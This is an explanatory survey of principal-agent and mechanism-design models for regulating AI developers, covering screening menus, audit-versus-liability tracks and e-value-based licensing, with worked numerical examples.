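# Principal-agent models of regulating an AI developer when its risks are private or still being learned

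## The regulator, the developer and what each of them knows

A principal-agent model describes two parties with different interests and knowledge. The principal sets the rules, and the agent acts under them and knows something the principal cannot see. Economists built such models for employers and workers, insurers and their customers, and, from the early 1980s, governments and the monopolies they regulate, such as telephone and electricity companies. More recently, economists have applied these models to artificial intelligence, with a regulator as the principal and an AI developer as the agent. For example, the regulator may decide whether the developer can release a new AI system, but the developer knows far more about that system than the regulator does.

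The agent here is the company, not the AI system. Engineers also use "agent" for software that carries out tasks on its own, and a neighbouring literature treats that software as the agent and whoever delegates tasks to it as the principal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) are examples. *Governing AI Agents* casts doubt on whether economists' usual tools would work on such software, because financial rewards might not change how an AI system pursues its goals and it is unclear how anyone would fine one. A company has owners who want profits, so taxes, fees and fines give a regulator some influence over it.

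A regulator wants a certain behaviour from an AI developer but often cannot observe the developer's true costs, motives or day-to-day conduct, and the developer, knowing this, behaves strategically. The Harvard economist Roland Fryer gives this as the basic reason for using the principal-agent framework in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a Wall Street Journal column of March 2026, and he puts police departments and hospitals in the same position as the developer. Public utilities are an older case. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the 2014 economics prize, *Jean Tirole*, regulators used to let a utility earn up to a set rate of return and raised its prices when its costs rose, which left it with no real motive to keep costs down. In 1982 David Baron and Roger Myerson asked which of all conceivable schemes would serve a regulator best when only the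 firm knows its costs. In 1986 Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added the firm's effort to cut costs, which the regulator also cannot see.

### Types and hidden actions

An agent's type is a fixed fact about it that the principal cannot see. For example, a developer whose model could give real help with a cyberattack is a different type from one whose model could not. Types can also concern costs or beliefs. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study developers who differ in how risky they expect their products to be, which the regulator cannot observe. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, define the type as the whole probability distribution of results that a developer's system would produce when tested.

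A hidden action is something the agent does or fails to do that the principal cannot observe. For example, a developer may spend three months or three days looking for dangerous capabilities before a release and file much the same report. Tirole (2014), in *Market Failures and Public Policy*, describes a double asymmetry of information using the standard terms, adverse selection for what the firm privately knows and moral hazard for what it does unobserved.

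A regulator will find it hard to distinguish a firm's type from its effort. In the simplest version of the Laffont-Tirole model, a firm's cost is C = β − e, where β is its type (how expensive its technology is) and e is its effort to save money. The regulator sees C but not β or e, so a low cost may come from hard work or from technology that was inexpensive to begin with. Similarly, an AI model with a clean safety record after six months may be harmless, or it may be dangerous but well guarded.

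Developers keep their datasets, architectures, weights and training procedures secret, often under the protection of trade-secret law, so Singh and colleagues assume the regulator can only query the finished system from outside. Even accidents can stay hidden for a while. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal institute LawAI, cites the June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal, which came to light only later.

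None of this would matter much if both sides wanted the same thing, since the developer could report what it knows. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) gives three reasons why they may not. A developer may bear only part of the harm if its technology proves dangerous, collect an outsized share of the gains if it proves good, or mind risk less than society does. In the third case, the two could agree once the facts were known and still disagree while they are uncertain. For any of these reasons, the developer in the model wants to take the technology at least as far as the regulator would, and typically further, even when both hold the same beliefs.

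### Mechanisms, payments and their limits

A mechanism is the rule, announced in advance, that turns reports, choices or evidence into permissions and payments. For example, a rule might let developers that pass an outside audit release at once and make all others wait six months. A transfer is a payment between the regulator and the developer in either direction, such as a licence fee that the developer pays or a grant that it receives for safety testing. Theorists extend the idea to prohibitions. Koh and Sanguanmoo, for instance, model a ban on developing past some level as a tax that becomes infinite at that level.

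Real regulators rarely have the legal power to tax or subsidise a firm that sells directly to consumers, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes. Laffont and Tirole still included such transfers in their models because they wanted to derive the reasons for doing without them, rather than assume that transfers were unavailable.

Limited liability caps what the agent can pay. A startup with $50 million in assets cannot pay for $1 billion of damage, so threatening to charge it the full amount deters it no more than threatening to take the $50 million. The law can also cap penalties. Fryer cites the EU AI Act, whose penalties go up to 7% of global revenue.

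The participation constraint requires that the agent do at least as well inside the scheme as outside it. If a licence costs more than a developer expects to earn from its model, the developer will not build the model, or will launch it elsewhere, and the regulator will get neither the product nor the information. How much the constraint matters depends on whether the agent may refuse. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes a scheme for funding public goods that Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet devised in 1979. The scheme reaches a fully efficient outcome despite private information, but only where participation is mandatory.

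A scheme is incentive compatible when each type does best by choosing the option meant for it. If registering a model as low-risk brings lighter testing and no disadvantage, developers of risky models will register theirs as low-risk too, so the scheme is not incentive compatible. To prevent this, a regulator usually has to leave some types better off than they need to be. The surplus an agent keeps because the principal cannot see its type is called an information rent. For example, if a subsidy is large enough for developers that find safety expensive, a developer that can make its model safe cheaply keeps the money it doesn't need to spend.

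### The revelation principle

Rules that look sensible are often not incentive compatible. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example with one seller and one buyer. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with equal chances, and each knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends a price halfway between. If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at $0 can expect a profit of $30 by admitting it and $45 by claiming $80. Among plans that treat both sides alike and give both a reason to tell the truth, even the one with the most trade must rule out one in six of the deals between an eager party (a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100) and a reluctant one (a seller at $80 or a buyer at $20), although both would gain from them.

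A regulator cannot do better by tolerating some lying. Under the revelation principle, whatever a scheme achieves when everyone acts in their own interest, a scheme in which everyone reports truthfully can achieve too.

The proof starts with any licensing scheme, under which a developer of type t chooses the filing m(t), whether honest or misleading. A trusted mediator then replaces the scheme. It asks each developer for its type, works out which filing that type would have made, and grants the outcome that filing would have brought. A developer of type t that reports a different type t′ gets the outcome of m(t′). But it could have filed m(t′) under the old scheme and chose m(t), so it gains nothing by lying to the mediator.

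Theorists can limit their search to truthful menus, instead of considering every possible combination of forms, hearings, audits and appeals, because no other scheme can beat the best truthful menu. Such a menu has one option per type, each a bundle of permissions and payments. Finding the best one is an ordinary mathematical problem, in which the theorist maximises the regulator's objective subject to two sets of inequalities. One set ensures that no type prefers another type's option, and the other ensures that no type would rather stay out. Theorists then "translate back" the best menu, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences puts it, into something an agency could run.

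The revelation principle does not predict that developers will be honest. It also does not guarantee that a good menu will work as planned, because truth-telling is one equilibrium of the menu and there may be others with worse results. Finally, it assumes that the mediator can commit to following the announced plan after hearing the truth.

### Three kinds of learning

To learn, in these models, is to revise a probability in the light of evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule gives the revised probability:

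$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

P(H) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis H before seeing evidence E, and P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability after seeing it. Suppose a regulator thinks 20% of models are risky and has a test that 90% of risky models and 10% of safe models fail. If a model fails, the probability that it is risky rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. If it passes, the probability falls to just under 3%. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two posteriors average 20%, so the regulator can't expect in advance that the test will lower its estimate on average.

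Writers on regulation use the word "learning" for three different situations. In one, the developer knows its type from the start and the regulator infers it from behaviour or evidence. The Nobel Prize's *Market power and regulation* (2014) gives the example of a utility whose large profits under its first contract reveal that its costs are low. With AI, the evidence is often a set of test results, which depend partly on chance. Singh and colleagues point out that a model that fails on one sample of test cases may pass on another.

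A developer can also be unaware of its own risk type. *WSJ Opinion*, a blog summary of Fryer's column, mentions startups that are still learning about their own systems and treats them as an open problem for regulators. Such a company starts with no private information about its risk to reveal, so a menu meant to sort companies by risk cannot sort it. The company can learn its type by testing, but how hard it tests is a hidden action, and what it finds becomes new private information.

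The remaining case concerns a fact about the technology itself that is the same for everyone, such as whether AI of a certain power is harmful. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 model, the regulator and developer start with the same prior on this question, and the developer then learns privately as it builds. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model, everyone receives new information regardless of what anyone does, while in Joshua Gans's model it arrives only if people adopt the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two channels as learning by doing and learning by waiting. People learn about a technology by scaling it up, which risks an irreversible mistake, but they also learn something by waiting, which delays the benefits.

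### What learning changes

In a static mechanism, the developer's private information, called its type, is fixed and known to the developer from the start. The developer reveals its type once, by choosing from a menu of permissions and payments. The regulator then grants the permission, settles the payment and makes no further decisions.

When the risks are still being learned, information arrives later, so the timing of the rules matters. If the regulator offers a menu before any testing, the developer has little to report. Technology is irreversible in both of Koh and Sanguanmoo's models, just as people who have learned to build a bomb do not unlearn it, so a menu offered after release may come too late.

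How much the regulator learns also depends on the developer's incentives, because the developer can pay for a test or skip it, and can keep a bad result to itself. If the developer runs the test above three times, independently, and reports only passing results, a risky model yields at least one pass 27% of the time instead of 10%. After seeing a pass, a regulator who knows about the reruns should put the probability that the model is risky at about 6%, while one who doesn't will still put it at 3%.

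Learning also changes what the regulator wants to do next. It may be tempted to tighten a firm's terms after good news about the firm, so a firm that foresees this has a reason to hide the news. Economists call this the ratchet effect. If the regulator learns bad news about a technology, it may want to stop a project it had agreed to allow.

Koh and Sanguanmoo go further in their 2024 paper and doubt that a regulator can describe the learning in advance. It may be impossible to know what the industry will learn, how quickly, or whether it can learn anything. They cite a 2023 survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme risks from AI differed about a hundredfold. A regulator in this position cannot apply Bayes' rule to what the developer will see, because it does not know how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. Koh and Sanguanmoo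 therefore judge each rule by its payoff in the worst case.

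## A one-shot menu that sorts safe developers from risky ones

The simplest way to regulate a developer with private information is to offer it a choice once and hold it to what it picks. Economists first worked out the best such offer for monopolies. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) derives it as a menu of prices and subsidies for a firm that alone knows its costs. The regulator maximises a weighted sum of the firm's profit and the consumers' surplus (what buyers gain beyond the price they pay), subject to the participation and incentive compatibility constraints.

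Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give a version with two possible costs. The firm's cost per unit is c_L with probability φ and c_H, which is higher, otherwise. The regulator values a dollar of the firm's profit at α dollars of consumer surplus, where α lies between 0 and 1. The best prices are

$$p_L = c_L, \qquad p_H = c_H + \frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}\,(1-\alpha)\,(c_H - c_L)$$

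A low-cost firm charges its marginal cost, which is efficient. A high-cost firm has to charge more than its marginal cost, so it sells too little. The regulator accepts this inefficiency because a low-cost firm that pretended to have high costs would also have to sell too little, which makes pretending less profitable. The mark-up is larger when low-cost firms are common or when the regulator gives little weight to profits, and it disappears when the regulator values profits as much as consumer surplus (α = 1).

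*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) assumes that the regulator sees the firm's final cost but not its effort, so each option can specify a target cost as well as a payment. In Armstrong and Sappington's two-type version, the regulator holds the more capable firm to the efficient cost and lets the less capable firm run a higher cost than is efficient. Prices equal observed cost for both firms, so the waste comes from too little cost-cutting rather than too high a mark-up.

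### A menu for safety effort

The same reasoning applies to a regulator that pays an AI developer for safety work. In this example, the numbers are invented and money is in millions of dollars. The developer delivers q units of safety effort, such as tests and safeguards that the regulator can count. The public benefit is 10q − q²/2, so the first units are worth almost 10 each and later ones less. Each unit costs the developer either 2 or 4, with equal odds, and only the developer knows which. The regulator maximizes the public benefit minus its payment and puts no weight on the developer's profit (α = 0).

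If the regulator knew the developer's cost, it would buy effort until another unit was worth only what it cost. Another unit is worth 10 − q, so the regulator would buy 8 units from a low-cost developer and 6 from a high-cost one. It would pay them 16 and 24, just covering their costs. The benefits would be 48 and 42, leaving the regulator with 32 or 18, an average of 25.

These two offers fail when the regulator can't see a developer's cost. A low-cost developer that takes the offer of 24 for 6 units spends only 12 and keeps the other 12, whereas the offer meant for it leaves it no profit. Both types therefore take the offer meant for high-cost developers.

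To repair the menu, the regulator must satisfy two conditions. Writing t for payments and L and H for the two types, the high-cost developer must not lose money, and the low-cost developer must not gain by pretending:

$$t_H - 4q_H \ge 0, \qquad t_L - 2q_L \ge t_H - 2q_H$$

The regulator pays no more than it must, so both conditions hold with equality. This gives t_H = 4q_H and t_L = 2q_L + 2q_H. The low-cost developer spends 2q_L and keeps 2q_H, which is its information rent. The regulator's average payoff is then

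$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(10q_L - \tfrac{q_L^2}{2} - 2q_L - 2q_H\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10q_H - \tfrac{q_H^2}{2} - 4q_H\right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to q_L to zero gives 10 − q_L − 2 = 0, so q_L = 8. For q_H the condition is 10 − q_H − 4 − 2 = 0, so q_H = 4. The low-cost developer is paid 24 and keeps 8 after costs, while the high-cost developer is paid 16. If the high-cost developer took the larger job, it would spend 32 to earn 24, so it has no reason to misstate its type either. The regulator nets 24 from the low-cost type and 16 from the high-cost type, an average of 20.

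| Offer | Effort (low-cost, high-cost) | Payment (low-cost, high-cost) | Low-cost developer's rent | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator knows the cost | 8, 6 | 16, 24 | 0 | 25 |
| Best menu | 8, 4 | 24, 16 | 8 | 20 |
| Efficient effort from both types | 8, 6 | 28, 24 | 12 | 19 |
| One offer for everyone | 6, 6 | 24, 24 | 12 | 18 |
| Offer that only low-cost developers accept | 8, 0 | 16, 0 | 0 | 16 |

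The regulator cuts the high-cost developer's effort from 6 to 4 to reduce the rent it pays the low-cost developer. At 6 units, the last unit is worth what it costs, so a small cut loses almost nothing. But each unit cut reduces the rent by 2, because a low-cost developer that pretends to be high-cost saves 2 on every unit it delivers. At 4 units, the last unit is worth 6 and costs 4, so cutting further would lose as much as it saved. The cut from 6 to 4 loses 2 when the developer is high-cost and saves 4 when it is low-cost, so the regulator gains 1 on average. The regulator has no reason to cut the low-cost developer's effort, because the high-cost developer doesn't want to imitate it.

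High-cost developers therefore do less safety work than would be efficient. If two thirds of developers were low-cost, the regulator would ask high-cost developers for only 2 units, and at three quarters it would ask them for none. A regulator that counted a dollar of profit as worth half a dollar to the public would ask them for 5 units instead of 4. One that counted profit in full would ask for the efficient 6 and accept a rent of 12.

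The menu has a more serious limitation if high-cost developers also have the more dangerous models. The regulator would then want more effort from them than from low-cost developers, but no menu of payments and effort levels can achieve this. Any payment that persuades a high-cost developer to make the extra effort is even more attractive to a low-cost developer, which can do the extra work at half the cost. The regulator has to make everyone the same offer or find other evidence about which developers are dangerous.

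Private information sometimes costs the regulator nothing. Suppose the low-cost developer works cheaply only because it maintains a large safety team, at a fixed cost of 14 that the high-cost developer doesn't have. The regulator can pay 30 for 8 units and 24 for 6. A low-cost developer that took the smaller job would earn 24 and spend 26 (12 on the work and 14 on the team), while a high-cost developer that took the larger job would earn 30 and spend 32. Neither gains by taking the other's job, and neither keeps a rent. According to Armstrong and Sappington, this happens whenever the extra fixed cost falls in a middle range, here between 12 and 16.

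### When the regulator cannot pay

The menu depends on payments. If one option requires 8 units of effort and another requires 4, and neither comes with money, every developer will choose 4, which leaves the regulator with a single minimum for everyone. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, studied Baron and Myerson's problem without payments and found conditions under which the best rule is a simple cap on the firm's price. Under some of these conditions, the regulator sets the cap high enough for every firm to stay in business. When the conditions fail, the best rule can be a cap that drives out the highest-cost firms.

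A regulator that sets a minimum for safety effort would face a similar choice. Suppose every developer expects to earn 20 from its model and must pay for safety work itself. A high-cost developer can afford at most 5 units and a low-cost developer at most 10. A minimum between 5 and 10 brings more safety effort from low-cost developers but drives high-cost developers out of the market.

Even a regulator with the power to pay may be reluctant to do so. In the best menu above, the low-cost developer receives 24 for work that costs it 16. Auriol, Crampes and Estache point out that such payments are politically sensitive because they raise the firm's profit at the expense of consumers or taxpayers, who also vote. The regulator must also commit to paying, to avoid the ratchet effect.

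### Hidden effort without hidden types

So far the regulator could measure the developer's effort but couldn't see its cost. *A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024) covers the opposite case, in which everyone knows the costs but only the developer sees its effort. The principal is the end-user who pays for an AI system, rather than a regulator. The developer chooses high or low effort in aligning the system with ethical objectives. The user later sees the system's benefit π, but this depends partly on luck and so doesn't reveal the effort.

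If the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average profit, the user loses nothing by being unable to observe the developer's effort. The user offers to pay π − α, which is the whole benefit π minus a fixed sum α. Every dollar that effort adds to the benefit then goes to the developer, so the developer chooses the effort that the user would have demanded. The user sets α so that the developer is just willing to sign.

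For example, suppose a good outcome is worth 100 and a bad one 20. High effort costs the developer 10 and makes the good outcome 80% likely, while low effort costs 4 and makes it 50% likely. The average benefit is 84 with high effort and 60 with low effort, or 74 and 56 after subtracting the cost of effort. If the user sets α at 74, the developer breaks even on average with high effort and loses 18 on average with low effort. The user receives 74 whatever the outcome, which is the same as its average gain if it could observe effort and pay the developer 10 for high effort.

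In the safety-effort menu, the low-cost developer knew before signing that it was worth more than it appeared to be, so it could demand a share of the difference. In Yoo and Giannetti's model, the developer can't do this because it and the user know the same things when they sign. But the developer must be able to bear the losses. After a bad outcome, the developer in the example receives a system worth 20 and owes 74, on top of the 10 it has spent on effort. A risk-averse developer would want extra pay for taking this gamble, and the hidden effort would then cost the user something.

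Limited liability also restores the developer's rent. Suppose the developer can't pay anything after a bad outcome, so the user can only reward it for a good one. High effort costs the developer 6 more and raises its chance of the reward by 30 percentage points, so the smallest reward that makes high effort worthwhile is 20. The developer then receives 16 on average for effort that costs it 10, and the user's payoff falls from 74 to 68. Armstrong and Sappington derive the same result for regulated firms. When a firm can't bear losses and the regulator values consumers' gains above the firm's, the firm keeps a rent and the regulator settles for less effort.

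A regulator can't give a developer the whole public benefit of a safe system, but it can achieve something similar by making the developer pay for all the harm it causes, so that the developer saves a dollar for every dollar of harm it prevents. Hiriart and Thomas (2015), in *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly*, study several problems together. Their monopoly could cause large losses to other people but has limited liability, and the regulator can't observe its cost type, its efforts to cut costs or its spending on prevention. They are concerned that the firm's efforts to cut costs may conflict with its spending on prevention.

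### Fryer's two tracks

In his March 2026 column, Fryer proposes replacing uniform rules for AI developers with a menu of two tracks. He argues that the present rules can do harm. He has worked with companies that gave up hiring algorithms because of the legal exposure, although he says the algorithms chose more on merit than people did. Under his proposal, a developer on the first track would have lighter compliance duties but would open its systems fully to a certified auditor. A developer on the second would disclose nothing but would be strictly liable, meaning it would pay for the harm it caused whether or not it had been careless. A safe developer should choose the audit, while one with something to hide should fear the audit and choose liability.

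Whether developers sort themselves this way depends on the quality of the audit. In this example, again with invented numbers, a safe model causes expected harm of 2 and a risky one 20, so developers on the liability track pay those amounts on average. The audit track costs 1, plus a penalty F if the auditor flags the model as risky. The auditor wrongly flags 2% of safe models and correctly flags 50% of risky ones.

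A safe developer pays 1 + 0.02F on the audit track, where F is the penalty, and 2 on the liability track, so it chooses the audit if F is below 50. A risky developer pays 1 + 0.5F on the audit track and 20 on the liability track, so it chooses liability if F is above 38. The two types choose different tracks only if F is between 38 and 50. If F is lower, risky developers also choose the audit and risk being caught, and if it is higher, safe developers also choose liability to avoid the risk of a false alarm.

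If the auditor wrongly flags 3% of safe models instead of 2%, no penalty F can separate safe developers from risky ones. Safe developers will choose the audit only if F is at most about 33, but it still takes an F of at least 38 to deter risky ones. Before any penalty, the audit saves a safe developer 1 and a risky developer 19. The expected penalty must be large enough to offset the risky developer's saving but no larger than the safe developer's, so the auditor must flag risky models at least 19 times as often as safe ones. That ratio is 25 when the false-flag rate is 2%, but less than 17 when it is 3%.

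If the regulator rewards developers for passing, the audit can be less accurate and still separate safe developers from risky ones. Suppose the false-flag rate is 3%, the penalty is 40, and the regulator refunds the audit fee of 1 to developers that pass. A safe developer then pays 1.23 on average and a risky one pays 20.5. Under liability, they would pay 2 and 20, so only the safe developer prefers the audit. Even at a 10% false-flag rate, a reward of 4 and a penalty of 43 would separate them. Armstrong and Sappington show more generally that even an imprecise audit is enough to remove the rent of a risk-neutral firm with private costs if the regulator can set rewards and penalties of any size. If the law caps the penalty at a low enough level, the firm earns rent again.

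The auditor may also have reasons to be lenient. In the example without rewards, if the auditor flags fewer than 38% of risky models instead of 50%, again no penalty separates the types. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to letting developers choose among competing private certifiers, because a certifier that wants their business has a conflict of interest. Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risks.

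Limited liability can also break the menu by driving the safe developer away from the audit. Suppose the harm of 20 is a 1% chance of a disaster costing 2,000, and a safe model has a 0.1% chance of causing the same disaster. A developer with assets of 500 can lose at most 500, so under liability it expects to pay 5 if its model is risky and 0.5 if it is safe. The safe developer will avoid the audit even if there is no penalty, because the audit costs 1. If the regulator paid for the audit, a penalty between 10 and 25 would separate the types again. But a risky developer would still expect to pay only 5 for harm of 20, so it would have too little reason to make its model safer or keep it off the market.

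Fryer acknowledges that hidden actions complicate his proposal. Suppose a safe developer can save 0.5 by not monitoring its model after release, which raises the expected harm from 2 to 5. On the liability track, its expected payment would rise by 3, so it keeps monitoring. On the audit track, with a penalty of 45, it stops monitoring unless stopping raises its chance of being flagged by at least 1.1 percentage points. The audit attracts safe developers but may give them less reason to stay safe than liability would.

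### Developers that do not know their own type

Fryer leaves open the case where a developer doesn't know its own type, but this isn't always a problem for the regulator. In the safety-effort example, suppose the developer signs before it knows whether its cost is 2 or 4, and then finds out for free. The regulator can offer to pay the public benefit minus 25, which is 23 for 8 units or 17 for 6. A low-cost developer then delivers 8 units and gains 7, while a high-cost one delivers 6 and loses 7. The developer breaks even on average, so it will sign if it is risk-neutral, and the regulator gets 25, the same as it would get on average if it knew the cost.

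The regulator does better here because the developer signs before it has any private information it could use to get better terms. But this requires that the developer can't withdraw after bad news, can bear a loss of 7, and learns its type without effort. The last condition is the hardest to meet with AI, because testing costs money.

Fryer's tracks give a developer almost no reason to do that testing. In the example with a 2% false-flag rate and a penalty of 45, the audit costs a developer 1.9 if its model is safe and 23.5 if it is risky, while liability costs 2 or 20. A developer that thinks the two are equally likely would expect to pay 12.7 on average under the audit and 11 under liability, so it chooses liability.

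If the developer first learned its type, it would choose the audit when the model was safe and liability when it was risky. Its average cost would be half of 1.9 plus half of 20, or 10.95. Learning its type would save it only 0.05, so it will not pay for any test that costs more than that. The saving is small because the developer changes tracks only if it learns that the model is safe, and the audit then costs only slightly less than liability. A different penalty wouldn't help much, because the saving never exceeds 0.12 for any penalty from 38 to 50.

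The liability bill can give the developer a stronger reason to test if it can act on the result. Suppose the developer would earn 15 from releasing the model. Without a test, it releases the model and nets 4 on average. With a test, it would cancel the release if the model turned out to be risky, because the expected bill of 20 exceeds the earnings. Its average profit would rise to 6.55, so the test is now worth 2.55 to the developer, almost all of it from avoiding a harmful release.

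This incentive depends on whether the developer can pay. If the developer in the disaster example had assets of 500, its expected bill for a risky model would be only 5, so it would release the model whatever the test showed. It would also choose liability in either case, since the audit costs more than a safe developer's expected bill of 0.5. The test would then be worth nothing to the developer, and a regulator that wanted it done would have to require it or pay for it.

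## Licences that make developers stake money on test results

A developer that knows its model is unsafe may still apply for a licence and hope that the model passes its tests by luck. A regulator can discourage this by charging for each attempt. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) stud ​ied this problem with a drug regulator as the principal and a pharmaceutical company that pays for its own trial as the agent.

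Suppose a developer pays a fee of 10 to take a test, and 5% of non-compliant models pass it. (These numbers are again invented, with money in millions of dollars.) If a licence is worth 100, a non-compliant developer expects to win 5 for its fee of 10, so it stays out. If the licence is worth 400, the developer expects to win 20, so it applies. The regulator could then raise the fee to 20, or make the test strict enough that only 2.5% of non-compliant models pass. In general, if C is the fee, R is the value of the licence and α is the false-pass rate, non-compliant developers stay out when

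$$\alpha R \le C$$

How strict the test should be therefore depends on what the licence is worth. For drugs, the cost of the trials serves as the fee. According to *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), the US Food and Drug Administration typically wants either two successful trials at the 5% level or one large trial at the 0.5% level. If 5% of useless drugs pass each trial, one in 400 passes both. A company with a useless drug will then run the trials only if approval is worth more than 400 times what they cost. Testing an AI model may be much cheaper relative to the value of releasing it, in which case the regulator would have to add a fee or demand stronger evidence. The regulator would also have to estimate the value of the licence, which the developer probably knows better.

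A test can also be too strict. In a toy example by Singh and colleagues, the fee is 15% of what the licence is worth, so compliant developers stay out too if fewer than 15% of compliant models would pass.

Hossain and colleagues add that companies choose how much evidence to collect. A company whose product is worse than the existing standard runs the smallest trial allowed, because more data would only make its failure more certain. A company with a good product weighs the cost of each extra patient against a better chance of approval. A more lenient test can even make a product less likely to pass, if the company responds by running a much smaller trial. The regulator can still calculate a critical level of strictness. On either side of that level, each type of error either only rises or only falls as the test becomes stricter. Using data on three major drug categories, Hossain and colleagues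 found that the usual 5% standard fits the median revenues in those markets well.

### Evidence as a bet

Under a pass-or-fail test, a model that barely passes gets the same licence as one with a perfect record. A regulator could instead make the licence more valuable as the evidence improves, for example by allowing the developer to serve more users. To keep non-compliant developers out, the regulator needs to limit what they would gain on average.

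Statisticians have a measure of evidence that suits this purpose. An e-value is a number E, never negative, that is calculated from test results and averages at most 1 if the developer is non-compliant:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[E] \le 1 \quad \text{for every non-compliant } P$$

Here P is the probability distribution of the developer's test results. An e-value E can be read as the amount a gambler holds after staking 1 on the developer being compliant, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable to the gambler if the developer were not compliant. A large E means either the gambler was very lucky or the developer is compliant.

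According to Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Bates and colleagues proved that a scheme deters all non-compliant developers if and only if every payout it offers is the fee multiplied by an e-value. The developer is then gambling with the fee as its stake.

Suppose a non-compliant model fails in 10% of test episodes and a compliant one in 2%. After each episode, the regulator multiplies the stake by the probability that a compliant model would produce that result, divided by the probability that a non-compliant one would. A clean episode multiplies the stake by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and a failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. For a non-compliant developer, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, so it can't expect to gain from any episode. The table shows the results after 50 episodes, with a fee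 of 10 and a licence worth at most 400.

| Failures in 50 episodes | Stake multiplied by | Value of licence | Chance if non-compliant | Chance if compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 400 (the cap) | 0.5% | 36% |
| 1 | 13 | 130 | 2.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 24 | 7.8% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 4 | 14% | 6% |
| 4 or more | less than 0.1 | less than 1 | 75% | 2% |

A non-compliant developer expects a licence worth 8.4, less than its fee, while a compliant developer expects one worth 199. With a pass-or-fail test, the regulator would have to reject any model that failed even once, because allowing one failure would pass 3.4% of non-compliant models, above the limit of 2.5%. A compliant developer would then expect a licence worth only 146.

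The regulator could do better still by awarding 400 for a perfect record, 277 for one failure and nothing otherwise. Non-compliant developers would then receive exactly 10 on average, and compliant ones 249. But this rule works only if everyone agrees to stop at 50 episodes, whereas the multiplying stake allows testing to stop at any time.

A developer may want to stop testing when it is ahead. Chugg and colleagues study schemes in which evidence accumulates and the developer decides when to stop. They show that these schemes deter non-compliant developers, however they decide when to stop, exactly when the payout divided by the fee is an e-process. An e-process is a running total that remains an e-value whenever anyone stops it, and the multiplying stake in the example is an e-process. Stopping after a lucky streak doesn't help a non-compliant developer on average, and starting again costs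 another fee. However, the regulator must see every episode, because a developer that could hide its failures would always appear to be ahead.

A regulator that releases a licence in stages may be unable to take back what it has already granted if later results are worse. If it granted the highest value the stake had reached, non-compliant developers would profit from temporary luck. Chugg and colleagues suggest releasing the licence at set milestones in the stake's growth instead. The chance that a non-compliant developer's stake ever reaches *a* times its starting value is at most 1/*a*. With a fee of 10, the regulator could grant a licence worth 20 when the stake reaches four times its starting value and add another 100 when it reaches twenty times. A non-compliant developer would expect to receive at most 20/4 + 100/20 = 10, which is no more than the fee.

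Deterrence works only on developers that know they are non-compliant. One that wrongly believes its model is safe will pay the fee and try for a licence, although its chance of ever multiplying its stake by 40 is still at most 2.5%. The cost of testing can also keep good products off the market when developers are unsure of them. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes that the regulator refund part of the testing costs of products it approves. In the paper's simulations with data on antibiotics, step-by-step trials with this subsidy raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard trials.

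### Which requirements a licence can enforce

Singh and colleagues apply this approach to AI in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. In their model, the regulator sees only a system's results on test cases. The regulator offers a menu of licences, each of which sets a maximum price for the developer's service based on those results, up to a cap of R. The developer pays a fee C, which is less than R, and chooses a licence before the test.

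Writing π(Z) for the value of licence π after results Z, the regulator wants the menu to satisfy two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\pi(Z)] \le C \quad \text{for every non-compliant } P \text{ and every licence } \pi$$

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\pi(Z)] > C \quad \text{for every compliant } Q \text{ and at least one licence } \pi$$

Singh and colleagues call it a perfect market outcome when no non-compliant developer can expect to recover its fee and every compliant developer can find a profitable licence. They prove that this outcome is possible if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. Statisticians call such a set a credal set.

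A set is convex if it contains every blend of its members. Suppose two non-compliant developers each expect at most C from a licence. A developer that randomly switches between their models expects an average of the two amounts, which is also at most C. No menu can deter the first two developers and still be profitable for the third, so the regulator must count the third as non-compliant too. A closed set includes its boundary, so if the limit on failures is 10%, for instance, a developer at exactly 10% must count as non-compliant.

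The converse relies on a standard theorem in geometry. If the non-compliant set is closed and convex, then for any compliant developer, some way of scoring test results gives it a higher average than any non-compliant developer. The regulator can rescale these scores so that non-compliant developers expect at most C and the compliant developer expects more. Repeating this for every compliant developer produces the menu.

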